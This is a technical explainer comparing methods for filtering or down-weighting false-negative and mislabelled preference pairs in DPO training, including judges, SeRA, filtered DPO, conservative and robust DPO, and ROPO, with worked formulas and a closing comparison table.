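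A checker needs a reference answer and a task with a clear definition of which answers are equivalent. Reward models and language-model judges also work on open-ended prompts. They can keep the hard negatives that a similarity filter drops, because they can give a low score to a near-copy of the target that contains a serious mistake. The reward-model filter in Liu and colleagues' comparison kept such negatives.

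A reward model needs training on preference data from a similar task, and it will reproduce the biases in those data, such as a bias towards long answers. An LLM judge needs no such training but can be expensive. GPT-4's preference labels cost $34,000 in one project, according to *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025).

Judges can also be too strict, and testing them only on bad examples won't reveal this. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several models judge the actions of software that operates a phone. The models looked at screenshots from before and after each action and decided whether it was a valid step towards the user's goal. People had verified the correct verdict for all 1,082 actions. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, rejected 95% of the invalid actions but accepted only 51% of the valid ones. By these figures, about 298 of the 744 actions it rejected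 were valid, so 40% of its rejections were false negatives.

Guo and colleagues did not rely on GPT-5.2's verdicts alone to train their own model. GPT-5.2 made the first judgement on 880 other actions, and the authors then checked and corrected it. They built the DPO pairs as follows:

1. Sample five responses to each input from the model in training. Each contains an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict.
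2. Put the responses whose verdict matches the checked label in one pool and those with the opposite verdict in another. Discard duplicates and badly formatted responses.
3. Drop the input if its label is still in dispute or if either pool is empty.
4. Keep at most two rejected responses and pair each with a correct one.

This produced 559 pairs. Each input could produce up to two, so at least 321 of the 880 inputs (36%) produced none. Dropping those inputs is the same remedy as skipping easy prompts in a similarity filter, except that here the samples themselves show which prompts are easy.

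The procedure keeps both near-misses and obvious errors because it doesn't rank the rejected responses by difficulty. Its weakness is that a response with the right verdict but a bad explanation can still become the preferred example. The finished model judged 82.2% of the actions correctly, up from 78.4% before the last two stages of training. One of those stages was reinforcement learning, so the contribution of the DPO pairs is unknown.

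### Selecting pairs by the model's own reward

Ko and colleagues avoid outside judges by using the implicit reward from the DPO loss. They call SPIN's assumption that the reference answer is better than the model's own "very limiting". Their method, SeRA, first trains on all the available pairs. For the next round, it keeps the pairs whose two answers differ most in implicit reward. It also samples new answers to each prompt, pairs the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest, and keeps the new pairs with the largest gaps.

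Models trained on pairs selected this way beat their starting model more often than models trained on all pairs or on pairs selected by GPT-4's scores. Their rewards also depended less on answer length. The advantage held for several model sizes, datasets and losses.

These experiments used pairs that people or other models had already compared. The method is riskier when the rejected answers are unchecked samples, because the first round trains the model to prefer anything that resembles a target. A large gap may then only mean that the sample is written in a different style, so a correct answer in an unusual form could be kept as a negative as easily as a wrong one. A near-miss is likely to have a small gap and be dropped, which is the same mistake a similarity filter makes.

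### When the target is the worse answer

In some pairs, the problem is the preferred answer. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for this. Before each pass over the data, the model being trained generates a new answer to every prompt. If a reward model scores that answer above the preferred one, the method permanently drops the pair.

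The tests used dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A quarter of the answers came from the original dataset and the rest from the fine-tuned model. On the helpfulness data, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 54.3% of the time after ordinary DPO and 62.8% after filtered DPO. On the harmlessness data, the figures were 89.1% and 94.4%. Filtering did not lengthen training, because the dataset shrank with every pass.

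That shrinkage can remove good targets too, because the filter compares each target with a single random answer. A target that is better than 70% of the model's answers has a 30% chance of being dropped in each pass, so only 17% (0.7⁵) of such targets would remain after five passes. Comparing the target with the average score of several answers would be more reliable. However, Morimura and colleagues also tried dropping a pair only when the new answer scored higher by a margin. This made fewer wrong deletions but missed more poor targets, and the trained model got worse.

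They filter only the preferred side because they believe raising a bad answer's probability does more harm than lowering a good one's. A model that becomes less likely to give one good answer still has many others. They also argue mathematically that a small DPO step changes an answer's probability roughly in proportion to its current value, so if the preferred answer is $\delta$ times as likely as the rejected one, its probability moves about $\delta$ times as much. They expect $\delta$ to exceed 1 as training proceeds.

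With self-generated responses, the argument can support the opposite conclusion. The model is often more likely to give its own sample than the target, as it still was in the second round of SPIN on Zephyr-7B. $\delta$ is then below 1, and the rejected answer's probability changes more. Pan and colleagues' experiments support the original conclusion better, since changing the preferred answers affected their results far more than changing the rejected ones. Filtered DPO does not remove false negatives whose targets are good, so a developer may also need to filter the rejected answers.

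### Losses for reversed labels

Changing the loss can make bad pairs less harmful without removing them. The best-known methods assume that a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, spread at random, are reversed, so that the better answer is labelled as rejected. If $h = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$ is the gap in implicit reward, the ordinary DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(h)$.

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

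$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\eta)\log\sigma(h) - \eta\log\sigma(-h).$$

This loss is smallest when $\sigma(h) = 1-\eta$. Training therefore widens the gap only until the model's confidence matches the reliability of the labels, and narrows it if it goes past that point. With $\eta = 0.15$, that point is $h = \log(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.73.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the second term instead:

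$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(h) + \eta\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\eta}.$$

Averaged over random reversals, this corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would give. Multiplying the loss at $h$ by $1-\eta$ and the loss at $-h$ by $\eta$, then adding them, cancels the $\log\sigma(-h)$ terms and leaves $-\log\sigma(h)$ with a coefficient of $[(1-\eta)^2-\eta^2]/(1-2\eta) = 1$. The correction is right only on average. For a single pair, the loss can fall without limit as the gap grows, so a model can keep lowering it by memorising its pairs.

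Both methods cost almost no extra computation but require an estimate of $\eta$.

### Reversed pairs and ties

A false negative is often a tie rather than a reversed pair. In a reversed pair, the good answer is labelled as rejected and the bad one as preferred, so swapping the labels fixes it. If the target and the sample are equally good, swapping doesn't help, because the ideal reward gap is zero. The correction for reversed labels is therefore suitable only when the sample is clearly better than the target.

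A result by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, makes the difference precise. Let $P$ be the true probability that people prefer the first of two answers. If a fraction $\eta$ of labels are reversed, the best solution under the DPO loss gives the first answer a preference probability of

$$P + (1-2P)\,\eta.$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the model learns 0.66 instead of 0.9. With $P = 0.5$, a tie, it learns 0.5 whatever $\eta$ is, so random reversals do no damage to ties on average. In a self-generated dataset, a label that always favours the target does damage ties, and these losses do not model that kind of label.

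Suppose that 30% of the rejected answers are as good as their targets and the rest are worse. The choice of winner is arbitrary in a tie, so one might count half of the ties as reversed and set $\eta$ to 0.15. At the first training step, every gap is zero, so conservative DPO multiplies every update by 0.70 and robust DPO multiplies it by 1.43, for true and false negatives alike. Changing the learning rate would have the same effect. Later in training, conservative DPO pushes every pair toward a gap of 1.73, which is too large for a tie and may be too small for a clear error.

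### ROPO

Liang and colleagues combine a new loss with a filter. Their loss gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(h)\big],$$

where $\alpha \ge 1$ sets how cautious the training is. Unlike ordinary DPO, ROPO reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks strongly against their labels, because those labels may be wrong.

The table compares the four losses for a pair the model ranks against its label ($h = -2$), a pair it can't separate ($h = 0$) and a pair it ranks as labelled ($h = 2$), with $\eta = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 10$ as example settings.

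| Loss | Weight at $h = -2$ | Weight at $h = 0$ | Weight at $h = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.73 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Robust DPO | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ROPO | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

Only ROPO gives the first pair less weight than the second. But it gives nearly its highest weight to pairs with a gap of zero, where ties tend to stay, so it emphasizes false negatives of this kind when it should downweight them.

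ROPO's filter may help more. After a period of training, ROPO drops a chosen fraction of the pairs, those with the largest losses, then trains again. It also samples new answers to recover some of the information in the dropped prompts. It does not require an outside model. Reversed pairs should have the largest losses, followed by ties, so a strict enough filter would remove some ties. It would also remove hard negatives the model has not yet learned to recognise, because their gaps are also close to zero.

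Liang and colleagues also show why ordinary DPO's losses are a poor basis for such a filter. If 30% of labels are reversed and people prefer the better answer 60% of the time, a correctly labelled pair is sure to have a smaller loss than a reversed one only when the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, and a half-trained model is unlikely to be that close.

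In experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, ROPO's win rate fell by no more than 4% when 40% of the labels were artificially reversed. This is strong evidence that ROPO is robust to reversed labels, but not that it is robust to ties, which artificial reversal does not create.

### Treating the samples as unlabelled

The debiased contrastive loss assumes that some of the samples are good. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson et al., 2020) introduced it for training embedding models. Such training pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes each item away from randomly drawn ones, some of which happen to match it too. The loss treats the random items as an unlabelled mixture in which a share $\varepsilon$ are matches, and subtracts their estimated contribution.

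For an item $x$ with a known match $x^+$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/t}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/t} + N g},$$

$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,u_i)/t} - \frac{\varepsilon}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x,v_j)/t}\right],\; e^{-1/t}\right\}.$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $t$ is a positive constant called the temperature. The $u_i$ are $N$ unlabelled items, and the $v_j$ are $M$ further known matches. Suppose the average of the exponentials is 3 over the unlabelled items and 6 over the known matches, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The estimate for the true non-matches is then $(3 - 0.3 \times 6)/0.7$, or about 1.7. The second term in the braces is the smallest value the true average can take, and it keeps a noisy estimate from falling below that value.

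This picture suits self-generated responses well, since they are a mixture of good and bad answers. But the correction achieves little in DPO. Let $m = \varepsilon\mu_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_2$ be the average push from the unlabelled samples, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ as before. Subtracting the good answers' part gives a corrected update of

$$\mu_1 - \frac{m - \varepsilon\mu_1}{1-\varepsilon} = \frac{\mu_1 - m}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

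This is the ordinary update divided by $1-\varepsilon$, so a higher learning rate would again have the same effect. The correction matters more in the original loss, which sums over the samples inside a logarithm. To use it for chat, a developer would also need several good answers to each prompt and an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for each. With that much information, it would be simpler to filter the answers directly.

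### Which method to use

A developer can combine several of these methods, for example by using a checker for mathematics prompts and a reward model for the rest.

| Method | When to use it | What it needs | Main mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, with a small model rechecking the answers it fails | Tasks with a short, definite answer | Reference answers; about 6% more training time with TinyV | Fails correct answers in unusual forms; ignores faulty reasoning |
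| Reward model | Open-ended prompts similar to its training data | Preference data; far more computation per answer than an embedding | Favours features such as length; unreliable when two answers are close in quality |
| Judge model with human checks | Small or unusual datasets | A judgement for every answer, and people to correct them | Can reject many valid answers |
| Embedding similarity | Open-ended prompts without a suitable reward model or an affordable judge | A small embedding model and good targets | Drops near-misses; keeps correct answers that look unlike the target |
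| Implicit reward gap (SeRA) | Pairs that someone has already compared | A first round of training | Drops near-misses; repeats errors from the first round |
| Filtered DPO | Datasets with many poor targets | A reward model and new samples in every pass | Drops some good targets by chance; ignores false negatives |
| Conservative or robust DPO | Labels reversed at random | An estimate of the share reversed | Treats ties like all other pairs |
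| ROPO | Reversed labels, with no outside model to find them | Repeated training and filtering | Gives ties a high weight; may drop hard negatives |
| Debiased contrastive loss | Training an embedding model | The share of accidental matches and several known matches | Amounts to a change of learning rate in DPO |
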